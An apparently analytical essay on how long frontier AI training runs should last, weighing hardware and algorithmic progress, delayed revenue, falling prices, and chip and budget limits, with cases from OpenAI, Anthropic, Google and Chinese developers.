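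Both runs do the same amount of computation, assuming that doubling the chips halves the time. But the three-month run can start three months later, with better chips and methods. A one-month run has the same advantage over a three-month run, and so on, so there is no longer a best duration at 1/*g*. Renting chips by the hour leads to the same result.

Allowing for resale and reuse makes the best run shorter than 1/*g*, so the formula still works as an upper limit. Developers can't shorten the run to a day by using an enormous number of chips, as this reasoning would imply if taken literally, because they couldn't get the chips and because training does not speed up indefinitely as chips are added.

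A developer that can't buy or rent more chips gains only better methods by delaying a run, because waiting doesn't improve the chips it already owns. If methods improve 3x a year and the chips sit idle until the run starts, the best duration is 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. If the developer uses the chips for something else in the meantime, it loses less by waiting, so the best run is shorter. At that rate of progress, even a company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has little reason to train for much longer than a year.

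In 2022, hardware failures were another reason to expect short training runs. Sevilla and colleagues pointed to the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose developers could not train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 servers because so many faults had to be handled manually. Failures matter less now, since Meta lost little time to them when it trained Llama 3.1 on far more chips.

### Changing chips and methods during a run

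The more a developer can improve a run already under way, the less it loses by starting early. Adding chips is easier than making other improvements. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a system that splits a run between several groups of chips. Each group trains its own copy of the model and exchanges pieces of it with a central program, without waiting for the other groups. A new group can join during the run by copying the current state from one of the others.

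The Google team tested this by pretraining a model with 2 billion weights. Four groups of chips trained throughout and others joined from time to time, while the total compute stayed the same. Training took 25 per cent less time when the number of groups doubled for half of the computation, and 38 per cent less when it quadrupled. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. The time savings are almost exactly what perfect use of the added chips would give, so the reported times may leave out some overhead. With a conventional system, doubling the chips in the same way made the run slightly slower, partly because copying the model to the new chips took time.

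In another experiment, the team combined two generations of Google's TPU chips in one run. The slowest groups were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added random differences in speed. The model scored 55.3 on average on text tests and 37.0 on tests with images, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when all groups waited for each other. Douillard (2026) notes in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, that new chips don't arrive at every data centre at once, so a company that can mix generations doesn't have to wait for a complete set.

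These models are small: the largest in the paper has 9 billion weights, and Douillard reports a run with 12 billion across four regions of the United States. The 18 per cent difference in speed is also much smaller than one would expect between a company's old chips and the ones it would wait for. The experiments support Epoch AI's view that developers can add chips during a run, but they don't show how much a frontier run would lose by doing so.

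A half-trained model moved to newer chips will also probably run at lower utilisation than a model designed for them. Developers choose the shape of a model to fit the chips they have, and chips change between generations. A commenter on the forum version of Sevilla and colleagues' report pointed out that successive generations of Nvidia chips differ in memory, in the number formats they handle quickly and in how fast they exchange data.

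Methods are harder to change during a run than chips. Developers can resume a run from a saved state with a different learning procedure or better data, but a new network design usually means starting again. The commenter's best example is OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system with the 296-day run. OpenAI kept changing the system's design and settings during training, then trained a new version, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun won 98 per cent of its games against the original after only 20 per cent as much training.

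Even though OpenAI could and did change its methods during the run, a fresh start was about five times as efficient. This is a single case of reinforcement learning on a video game, and the game changed during the original run, so language models may well behave differently. OpenAI couldn't have skipped the long run, because that was how it found the final design. But a company that could have learned better methods from small experiments or from its rivals would have gained a lot by waiting.

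One can put a limit on how much mid-run changes could matter. Suppose that every new method entered the run on the day it appeared, at no cost, while the chips stayed the same. Early training would then still be less productive than late training, but starting early would no longer hold back the rest of the run. The best duration would be

*L = ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S*

At the 2025 rates this is about 17 months (1.4 years), twice as long as with frozen methods. Real developers can bring only some improvements into a run already under way, so their best duration should be between 9 and 17 months if nothing else in the model changes. If they could also replace their chips at no cost, there would be no argument for waiting.

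### Whether developers behave this way

The 2023 study compared the 95 runs with the model's limits at the time, which were 42.6, 9.96, 9.12 and 5.4 months, depending on the case. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which contradicted the 5.4-month limit but was consistent with the other three. This agreement is weak support for the theory, since almost any theory with a limit above six months would have passed the same test.

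The study also found little sign that developers were making the trade-off the model describes. The chips they used had come out 2.54 years earlier on average, so developers got about half the price-performance they could have had. Among runs that used more than 10²⁰ FLOP, the chips were three years old. If developers had been choosing between longer runs and better chips, the longer runs in a given year should have used chips with worse price-performance. The study found this pattern only in 2016, for which it had just four runs.

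The study also found that longer runs delivered far more compute per dollar of chips, but this is weak evidence that developers could have done better by training longer. The study calculated compute per dollar by multiplying the price-performance of the chips by the length of the run, and the lengths ranged from hours to months, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. It also charged each run the full price of its chips, as the model does, so a two-day run looked extremely wasteful even if its developer kept using them for years. The result does show that most of the runs were far below the ceiling, as one would expect in a sample full of small models.

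Members of EleutherAI said that they and other researchers don't generally try to maximize compute per dollar, and don't think much about delaying a run to use better hardware. Large jumps between chip generations make hardware progress too hard to predict. New methods can even make runs longer, because researchers may decide to adopt them during training. EleutherAI is not a frontier company, and frontier companies may know more about when their next chips will arrive, but there is no obvious reason they would find the next breakthrough in methods easier to predict.

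Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the model, had given a more favourable account in 2022. In a reply below the forum version of Sevilla and colleagues' report, he wrote that run lengths "aren't far off" from what the analysis suggested might be optimal. However, that version still gives 2.5 months, rather than the corrected 6.5, for the case with all three kinds of growth. The five largest models of 2022 in Epoch AI's list trained for a median of 60 days, which is close to the original figure but less than a third of the corrected one. Some of the agreement he saw may therefore have come from the error.

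The 2023 study reported more than 95 per cent confidence that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85 per cent confidence that it would not do so in future. It still found the model's upper limits plausible. Based on the longest runs up to then, it roughly estimated that no run before 2030 would last much more than six months.

Jaime Sevilla replied that the argument remained coherent and provided "a compelling upper bound", even though developers decide differently in practice. As he understood it, they mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. He still expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding" as long as chips and methods kept improving as fast as in recent years.

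Sevilla is right that the limit holds even if no company calculates it. At these rates, a company that trains for two years will end up with less than half the effective compute of a rival that spends the same money on a nine-month run. After one or two such failures, companies would stop training for that long. The disadvantages of releasing late also favour shorter runs, so leaving them out makes the estimated limit too long, if anything.

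But competition can enforce this limit only loosely. The difference between a nine-month and a twelve-month run is about 6 per cent of effective compute, which no company would notice among the other differences between its models and its rivals'. The evidence also doesn't support calling training time "binding" in the strict sense. The developers of the largest runs of known length stopped after about three months, and raising the ceiling from nine months to twelve would not make such developers train longer.

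## When a longer run stops paying for the firm

Epoch AI's nine-month ceiling considers only effective compute per dollar, but a company also cares about when it can start selling the model. Another month of training improves the model but delays revenue and gives rivals a month to catch up. The most profitable run may therefore be shorter than the most efficient one. How much shorter depends on how quickly a model loses value when its release is delayed, and estimates of that rate from price data differ by a factor of more than four.

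### What a month of delay costs

The best public estimate of postponed revenue is for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates from press reports that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its products in those four months and spent about $4 billion on the chips that ran them, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion.

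OpenAI's monthly revenue grew from about $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December. If GPT-5 caused all of this growth, and releasing it a month later would have delayed the growth by a month, OpenAI would have lost about $0.7 billion in revenue by the end of the year, or roughly $0.2 billion in gross profit. Some of the growth would have happened without GPT-5, so the real loss would probably have been smaller, unless many customers had left for a rival during that month and stayed away.

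Delay hurts more when rivals' releases determine how long a model stays competitive. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to earn that back. It replaced GPT-5 after four, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three. If rivals' release dates are fixed, launching a month late shortens a four-month useful life by a quarter.

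Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, to measure how long models stay ahead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Companies lose their advantage more slowly than the seven-week figure suggests. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and the new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5 all lost first place to another OpenAI model.

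How fast the frontier moves is a better guide to how much a delay hurts a firm's lead. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that would have been four points ahead loses its lead if it comes out three and a half months later.

New models also come out faster than developers have been pretraining them. The release dates in Epoch AI's data give these intervals for the main model lines of three companies:

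| Company | Releases | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 56, 28, 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 (May 2026) | 73, 70, 42 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 93 |

If pretraining still takes about three months, OpenAI and Anthropic must either be overlapping their runs or releasing several versions of the same base model.

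A long run also ties up chips. One more month on 100,000 chips costs $180 million to $250 million at the $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour in the press estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That cost is small next to Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

But the rental price understates the cost if the company has paying customers it can't serve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what customers lose when capability research slows down. They wait longer both for better models and for the chips that the research would have freed. Extending a single run causes the same two delays. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If so, every chip kept in training could have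 been earning money elsewhere. But Anthropic also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs, so some training chips may have no such alternative use.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that, by his estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. He called such a run "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips for users and experiments.

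Finally, the longer a run takes, the longer the company waits to find out whether it worked. Sevilla and colleagues noted in 2022 that bugs sometimes force developers to throw away half-finished runs. A run can also finish without errors and still disappoint. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5, its largest pretrained model at the time, worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. He is an outsider, and OpenAI may have seen it differently. Either way, developers can track many measures during pretraining and still not know how a model will compare with its rivals after both have been through post-training.

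### How fast prices fall

A model released late may have to sell for less, because competitors by then offer the same capability more cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year (1.6 to 2.3 in natural logarithms). On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Earlier estimates by Epoch AI, based on the price per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

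Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. His index of posted prices, adjusted for capability, covers the whole range of models on sale. It fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (a rate of 0.51, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.11 to 0.89). The data were too weak to establish any decline in the price of a completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

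The two studies differ mainly in which models they follow. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score, and their estimates drop by almost half when they include models that were not the best value. A company about to release a frontier model probably faces something closer to the faster rates, since prices fall fastest at the highest levels of performance. But part of the fall in prices reflects lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 3x a year to better methods, which also make the late model cheaper to run, so its profit should fall more slowly than its price.

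The decline is also uneven. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when companies released cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, even though the lead on the Capabilities Index changed at least three times. A month's delay may cost a company almost nothing, or it may mean releasing just after a rival has cut the price of the same capability by a third.

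### A model of the best time to stop

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a finished model's value rises with its training compute, *C*, to the power *a*, and falls at a rate *r* for every year that training lasts:

*value = C^a × e^(−r × T)*

On a fixed cluster, compute is proportional to the duration, *T*. Training for a short extra time *d* then raises the value by a fraction *a* × *d*/*T* and lowers it by *r* × *d*. The two are equal when

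*T = a/r*

Suppose *a* is 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles the value, and *r* is 1.4, the combined rate at which methods and chips improve in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. The best duration is then 0.36 years, or 4.3 months. A company that has trained for three months gains about 15 per cent in value from a fourth month and loses 11 per cent through the delay, so it should continue. After six months, another month adds only 8 per cent and the delay still loses 11 per cent, so the company should already have stopped.

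As in the model of compute per dollar, small deviations from the best run length hardly matter. Any run of three to six months comes within about 3 per cent of the best value, but a nine-month run falls 16 per cent short of it, a one-year run 32 per cent and a two-year run 76 per cent.

The best duration, in months, changes a great deal with both parameters:

| Yearly rate of decay (*r*) | Basis for the rate | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
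|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Zhu's main estimate | 5.9 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.89 | Top of Zhu's interval | 3.4 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| 1.4 | Progress in methods and chips | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 1.6 | Prices falling 5x a year | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 2.3 | Prices falling 10x a year | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Interest and the risk of failure also add to *r*. Interest at 10 per cent a year shortens the 4.3-month run only slightly, to 4.0 months. A constant failure rate of 0.3 a year, which gives a year-long run about a one-in-four chance of turning out worthless, shortens the 4.3-month run to 3.5 months.

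The value of 0.5 for *a* is an assumption. It gives a run length close to the three months that the largest runs of known length have taken, but other plausible values give two months or nine, so the agreement doesn't show that 0.5 is correct.

The limited evidence on *a* is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later, yet GPT-5 scored higher on the Capabilities Index, 150 against 147. The compute estimates are speculative and OpenAI may have had better methods, but extra compute evidently doesn't guarantee a more valuable model. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3x to 18x a year, so some customers will pay far more for the best model than for one slightly behind it.

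The choice of *r* needs as much care. Suppose that customers care only about how a model compares with the frontier, so that a model with half the frontier's effective compute is worth the same fraction of the best model's value in any year. If the frontier's effective compute grows at 1.4 a year, the value of a delayed model falls at *a* × 1.4, and *a* cancels out:

*T = a/(a × 1.4) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months*

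This duration also maximises effective compute per dollar. The most profitable run is shorter only if delay costs the company more than falling behind in effective compute does. Delay may well cost more, through lost customers, idle demand for chips or the risk of failure, but nobody has measured these together. Best durations of four and nine months are both plausible.

Frontier developers rarely explain how they decide when to stop a training run. Jaime Sevilla describes them weighing further improvement against a later release, which is close to this model, but his account is second-hand. The closest statement from inside a developer is about when to start. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, in a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, said of large runs, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Experiments beforehand make a late failure less likely, and so a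 longer run less risky, but they also take time and chips.

### When a run of several years could pay

In the model, a two-year run is the best choice only if *a* is at least twice *r*. If *a* is 0.5, *r* would have to be 0.25 or less, which means a model finished nearly three years late would still be worth at least half as much as one finished today.

Slower progress could make much longer runs worthwhile. If methods stopped improving and only chips got better, the compute-per-dollar calculation would allow runs of up to 3.6 years. A partial slowdown would not be enough. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the frontier of the Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 now. If *r* fell in proportion, from 1.4 to 0.6, the best run would last ten months. At today's pace, a model that takes two years to train has to score 28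 points above the frontier at the start of its training just to match the frontier when it finishes. GPT-6 Astra, listed at 166 on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, is only 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier.

A longer run could also be worth the wait if a much better model would be far more valuable, for example because only a model above some level could replace whole jobs. On a fixed cluster, a two-year run uses six times the compute of a four-month run. With *r* at 1.4, the extra 20 months of delay cut the model's value by a factor of about ten, so six times the compute would have to make it more than ten times as valuable, which requires *a* to exceed 1.3. Even then, a company could often do better by spending the money on a bigger cluster and reaching the same compute sooner, so the two-year run makes sense only if the company can't get the chips.

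A model would stay valuable for longer if it had few rivals. GPT-4 kept its lead for nearly a year when few companies could train a comparable model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* mentions several things that could reduce competition again, including secret methods, more compute than anyone else, and models that keep learning from each customer's work, which would make it harder for customers to switch.

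But having only one or two rivals doesn't necessarily remove the pressure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down together. It finds that a longer lag between developing a capability and deploying it makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A company that suspects its only rival of cheating has good reason to hurry. A long run would be safer for a company whose rivals are far behind, or that has a verifiable agreement with them.

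State funding removes most of the commercial reasons for a short run, because a government that wants a model for its own use can do without revenue, doesn't lose customers when the model is late, and can bear the risk of a failed run. The technical reasons remain, since the government would still get more for its money by starting later with better methods. Even with a fixed stock of chips, the best run length at current rates of algorithmic progress is just under 11 months. The government may also have rival states to worry about. It might train for several years if it could neither buy new chips nor learn new methods from elsewhere, but its model would then probably be well behind the frontier.

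### Selling versions of a model still in training

The argument about postponed revenue depends on a company having nothing to sell until the run ends. The company could instead release a version after a few months, keep training the same base model, and release improved versions every month or two. Revenue would then start early however long training lasted, and the company would also learn early if something had gone wrong.

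The frequent releases of 2026 suggest that companies do something like this, though they seldom disclose which models share a base. *Can AI companies become profitable?* treats GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as versions of one generation but notes that GPT-5.2 may have a new base model, since it has a new knowledge cutoff and reportedly a new architecture. If so, OpenAI replaced GPT-5's base in its flagship model after about four months. GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored no higher on the Capabilities Index, so not every new version advances frontier capabilities.

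DeepSeek seems to have got more out of a single base model. Its scores on the index rose from 137 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 to 142 for the May version of R1 and 147 for V3.2 in December. Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute rise only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as one would expect if DeepSeek kept adding to an existing model. The gain of nearly ten points in just over eight months matches the frontier's pace over a year. Part of the gain came from first teaching the model to reason at length, which a developer can't repeat, and DeepSeek was behind the frontier throughout. Still, a base model evidently needn't be obsolete after four months.

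Most of this extra work was probably post-training. Releasing versions in the middle of pretraining is harder. Developers usually make the corrections to the weights smaller towards the end of pretraining, so a model taken out halfway is worse than one whose training was planned to end there. They can copy the unfinished model and finish training the copy separately, but that takes extra compute, and each version then needs its own post-training and safety tests.

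Where early releases are practical, they remove much of the commercial case against long training. The model with *T* = *a*/*r* then limits the time to the first release, and a company could keep training the same base for much longer. The base model would still age, however. If methods improve 3x a year, a fresh run started after *s* years works 3^*s* times as productively on the same chips. It catches up with the old run, had that continued, after

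*s/(3^s − 1) years*

A fresh run would take eight months to overtake a base model that had already trained for six months. It would take six months if the base model had trained for a year, and three months if it had trained for two years. A company that could bring some of the new methods into the old run would have longer, but it would still have to switch eventually. It could sell the latest version of the old model until the new one was ready.

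## Whether the calendar, the budget or the supply of chips sets the limit

A developer that ends a run after three months may be in a hurry to release the model, may have spent the run's budget, or may need the chips for something else. The length of the run doesn't distinguish these cases, but how the developer uses the rest of its chips and money does, and some information about that is public.

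If only the calendar limits a developer, it has no better use for its chips than the current run. It would put every available chip on that run, train nothing else, and still want more months at the deadline.

A cost-constrained developer stops training when its budget runs out, whether that takes one month or six, and would train more if the hourly price of compute fell.

A capacity-constrained developer has money but can't get chips quickly enough. It would make its training runs longer and pay extra for capacity at short notice. Any chip it gave to a training run would have to be taken from customers or experiments, so it would probably divide its chips among several uses.

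### Final runs as a share of research compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the cost of the final runs (pretraining plus post-training) of the models they released. The rest of the money went to other research, including models the companies never released. The last column below is calculated from the shares.

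| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Cut in other research that would pay for doubling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To price the final training runs, Denain and Wu converted an estimate of each model's FLOP into chip-hours, using the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, and multiplied by $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because a company pays for the compute months before the release.

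The OpenAI figure comes from press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for part of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. Over four years, the full cost would be $4 billion, and the share for final runs would fall to about 7 per cent.

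The shares for the two Chinese companies are even less certain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, and the lower range raises the estimated cost of a run. These are all shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic because experiments leave chips idle more often.

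Even so, shares this small make a strict budget limit on the final run unlikely. OpenAI could have doubled the size of its final runs in 2024 by cutting its other research by about a ninth. If their size had been what limited its models, it would presumably have done so.

But the 9.6 per cent figure makes OpenAI's final runs look smaller than they were, because it covers a whole year and a final run lasts only part of it. If a developer used all its research chips for one three-month run and then spent nine months on experiments, the run would account for only about 25 per cent of that year's research compute.

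GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, accounts for most of the company's 9.6 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, which suggests about 200,000 in the middle of 2024. The run therefore occupied between a fifth and a half of all OpenAI's chips, including those that served customers. That is a large share, but a purely time-constrained developer would have used all its chips for the run.

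A small share doesn't show that money was plentiful either. Experiments tell a developer which methods to use in the final run, and without them a bigger run may not be worth doing. Suppose the value of the finished model depends on the compute in the final run, *F*, and in experiments, *E*:

*value = F^u × E^v*

If the developer has a fixed total to divide between them, the best share for the final run is

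*u/(u + v)*

This share doesn't depend on the size of the total. A share of 10 per cent means only that *v* is nine times *u*, so one per cent more compute adds nine times as much value in experiments as in the final run. If such a developer's research budget doubled, it would keep the same share and double the size of its final run. So it could be cost-constrained in the strict sense even though the final run takes only a tenth of its money.

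Other evidence clearly shows that small developers have tight total compute budgets. MiniMax's research compute for a whole year cost little more than a third as much as GPT-4.5's final training run. Epoch AI calls such companies "compute-poor" and estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai together. More training time would not let them match a frontier run unless they also found the money for it.

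### What a longer run would cost the largest developers

Pricing a long training run is one way to test whether budget sets the limit for the largest developers. The table below gives the cost of renting 100,000 chips, roughly the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The two lower prices come from Infobae's cost estimate for the Astra run.

The highest price comes from a deal described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and for part of a second site, Colossus 2. Dividing the full $15 billion by a year of H100-hours at Colossus 1 alone gives about $5.70 per H100-hour. That is too high because some of the money pays for Colossus 2, but it serves as an upper figure for a tight market.

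| Length of run | Chip-hours | At $2.50 | At $3.50 | At $5.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 219 million | $0.55 billion | $0.77 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | 438 million | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 months | 876 million | $2.2 billion | $3.1 billion | $5.0 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A three-month run would have cost 3 to 5 per cent of that at the two lower prices and 7 per cent at the highest. A twelve-month run would cost four times as much, but the company would earn four quarters of revenue in that time, so the run's share of revenue would be no higher unless revenue fell. Greg Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A year on 100,000 chips would cost 4 to 10 per cent of that.

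These figures may be too low for a run like Astra's, which used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, using 100,000 Blackwell chips for a year would cost about $12.5 billion, or 19 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. That would be a serious expense even for a frontier developer, but Anthropic could pay it, since Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion.

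Profit is a stricter test than revenue of whether a lab can afford more chips. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts it at close to $1 billion. Even at the lowest price, renting another 100,000 chips for those three months would have used up more than half of that profit.

In practice, though, a developer that extends a run mostly keeps using chips it has already rented. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum payment whether or not it uses their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Another month of training on those chips adds little to the bill, and the developer mainly gives up the other work they could have done.

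Chips can earn far more from serving customers than they cost to rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers and took in $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. At that ratio, chips that rent for $180 million to $250 million a month could bring in $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a month. The true figure is probably lower, because new customers are likely to pay less than the average one and it takes time to find enough of them to fill 100,000 chips. Even so, a developer that can easily afford a longer run may decide against it because of the revenue it would give up.

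Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as its test case. The rental figures also suggest that the budget isn't what limits a frontier run, at least in 2026. Money could run short later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

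### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 while its spending was rising fast. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, counting both pretraining and post-training. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

OpenAI had too few chips to train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Josh You told Transformer that this would have taken 800,000 H100s running for months, and he thought OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. To repeat such an increase every two years, a company would have to expand its capacity tenfold each year, but OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year.

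A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, was more realistic. Josh You thought it would need at least 200,000 chips, which looks optimistic for a three-month run, because 200,000 H100s would take about five months at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 was equivalent to 386,000 H100s. That is also lower than 500,000, but both figures may be right if some of the 500,000 GPUs were older and slower. The next table uses the later estimate.

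| Length of a 10²⁷ FLOP run | H100s needed | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 325,000 | 84% |
| 6 months | 163,000 | 42% |
| 9 months | 108,000 | 28% |
| 12 months | 81,000 | 21% |

At $2 per chip-hour, any of these runs would have cost about $1.4 billion. That is roughly a sixth of the $9 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2025, so the company could probably have afforded one.

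OpenAI could not have had both the chips and the time for the run. A three-month run would have left almost no chips for customers and experiments. A nine-month run would have needed only about the same share of its chips as GPT-4.5 had, but if it had started in January 2025 it would have ended in the autumn, with much of the post-training still to do. By the end of 2025, when OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the three-month run would have needed only 19 per cent of them. The calendar and the supply of chips therefore jointly set the limit, since either more chips or a later deadline would have made the run possible.

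This assumes that OpenAI wanted a bigger run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had a better use for the compute. Around September 2024, researchers developed the post-training methods behind reasoning models, and these could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In the paper's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

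OpenAI could still have used the new methods on GPT-4.5, or scaled them up on a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for the necessary experiments, and enough good post-training data. Experiments on a large model are slower and more expensive than on a small one. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

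If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI was as short of time before the final training run as during it. A longer run would have achieved little without the experiments and data to make good use of it. A later release date would have helped, but OpenAI might have spent most of the extra time preparing.

These explanations are outsiders' inferences, and Transformer used Epoch AI's work as a key source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's research compute budget grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion while the final training run for its flagship model got smaller, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the smaller run. The case favours the supply of chips and the release date as explanations, along with better returns from using compute elsewhere, which is not a limit.

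### How developers divided their chips in 2026

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had more chips and knew how to scale up post-training. That seems to have happened. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports 100,000 or more Blackwell GPUs for Astra. These are equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s, several times the size of the cluster that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5.

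Yet 250,000 is only 14 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it must have had by the time it trained Astra. GPT-4.5 probably used a larger share of the company's chips than Astra did. OpenAI evidently had many chips that it did not use for its most important run, though one would expect it to have used them if the calendar were its only limit.

Some of those chips would have been hard to use in the same run. Transformer points out that spreading a run over several data centres makes it less efficient, and that in 2025 Colossus was thought to be the only site large enough for 10²⁷ FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, a little slower than the growth in OpenAI's total. So the largest cluster available for one run can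 be a tighter limit than the company's total number of chips.

Serving customers has also taken a growing share of compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three-quarters of its compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers.

In his post about Astra, Nvidia's Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs would come online next. As 박 (2026) points out in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, Huang gave neither a purpose nor a date, so OpenAI may use many of them to serve customers. Infobae, however, presents this as a plan to train the next model on all 400,000 at once.

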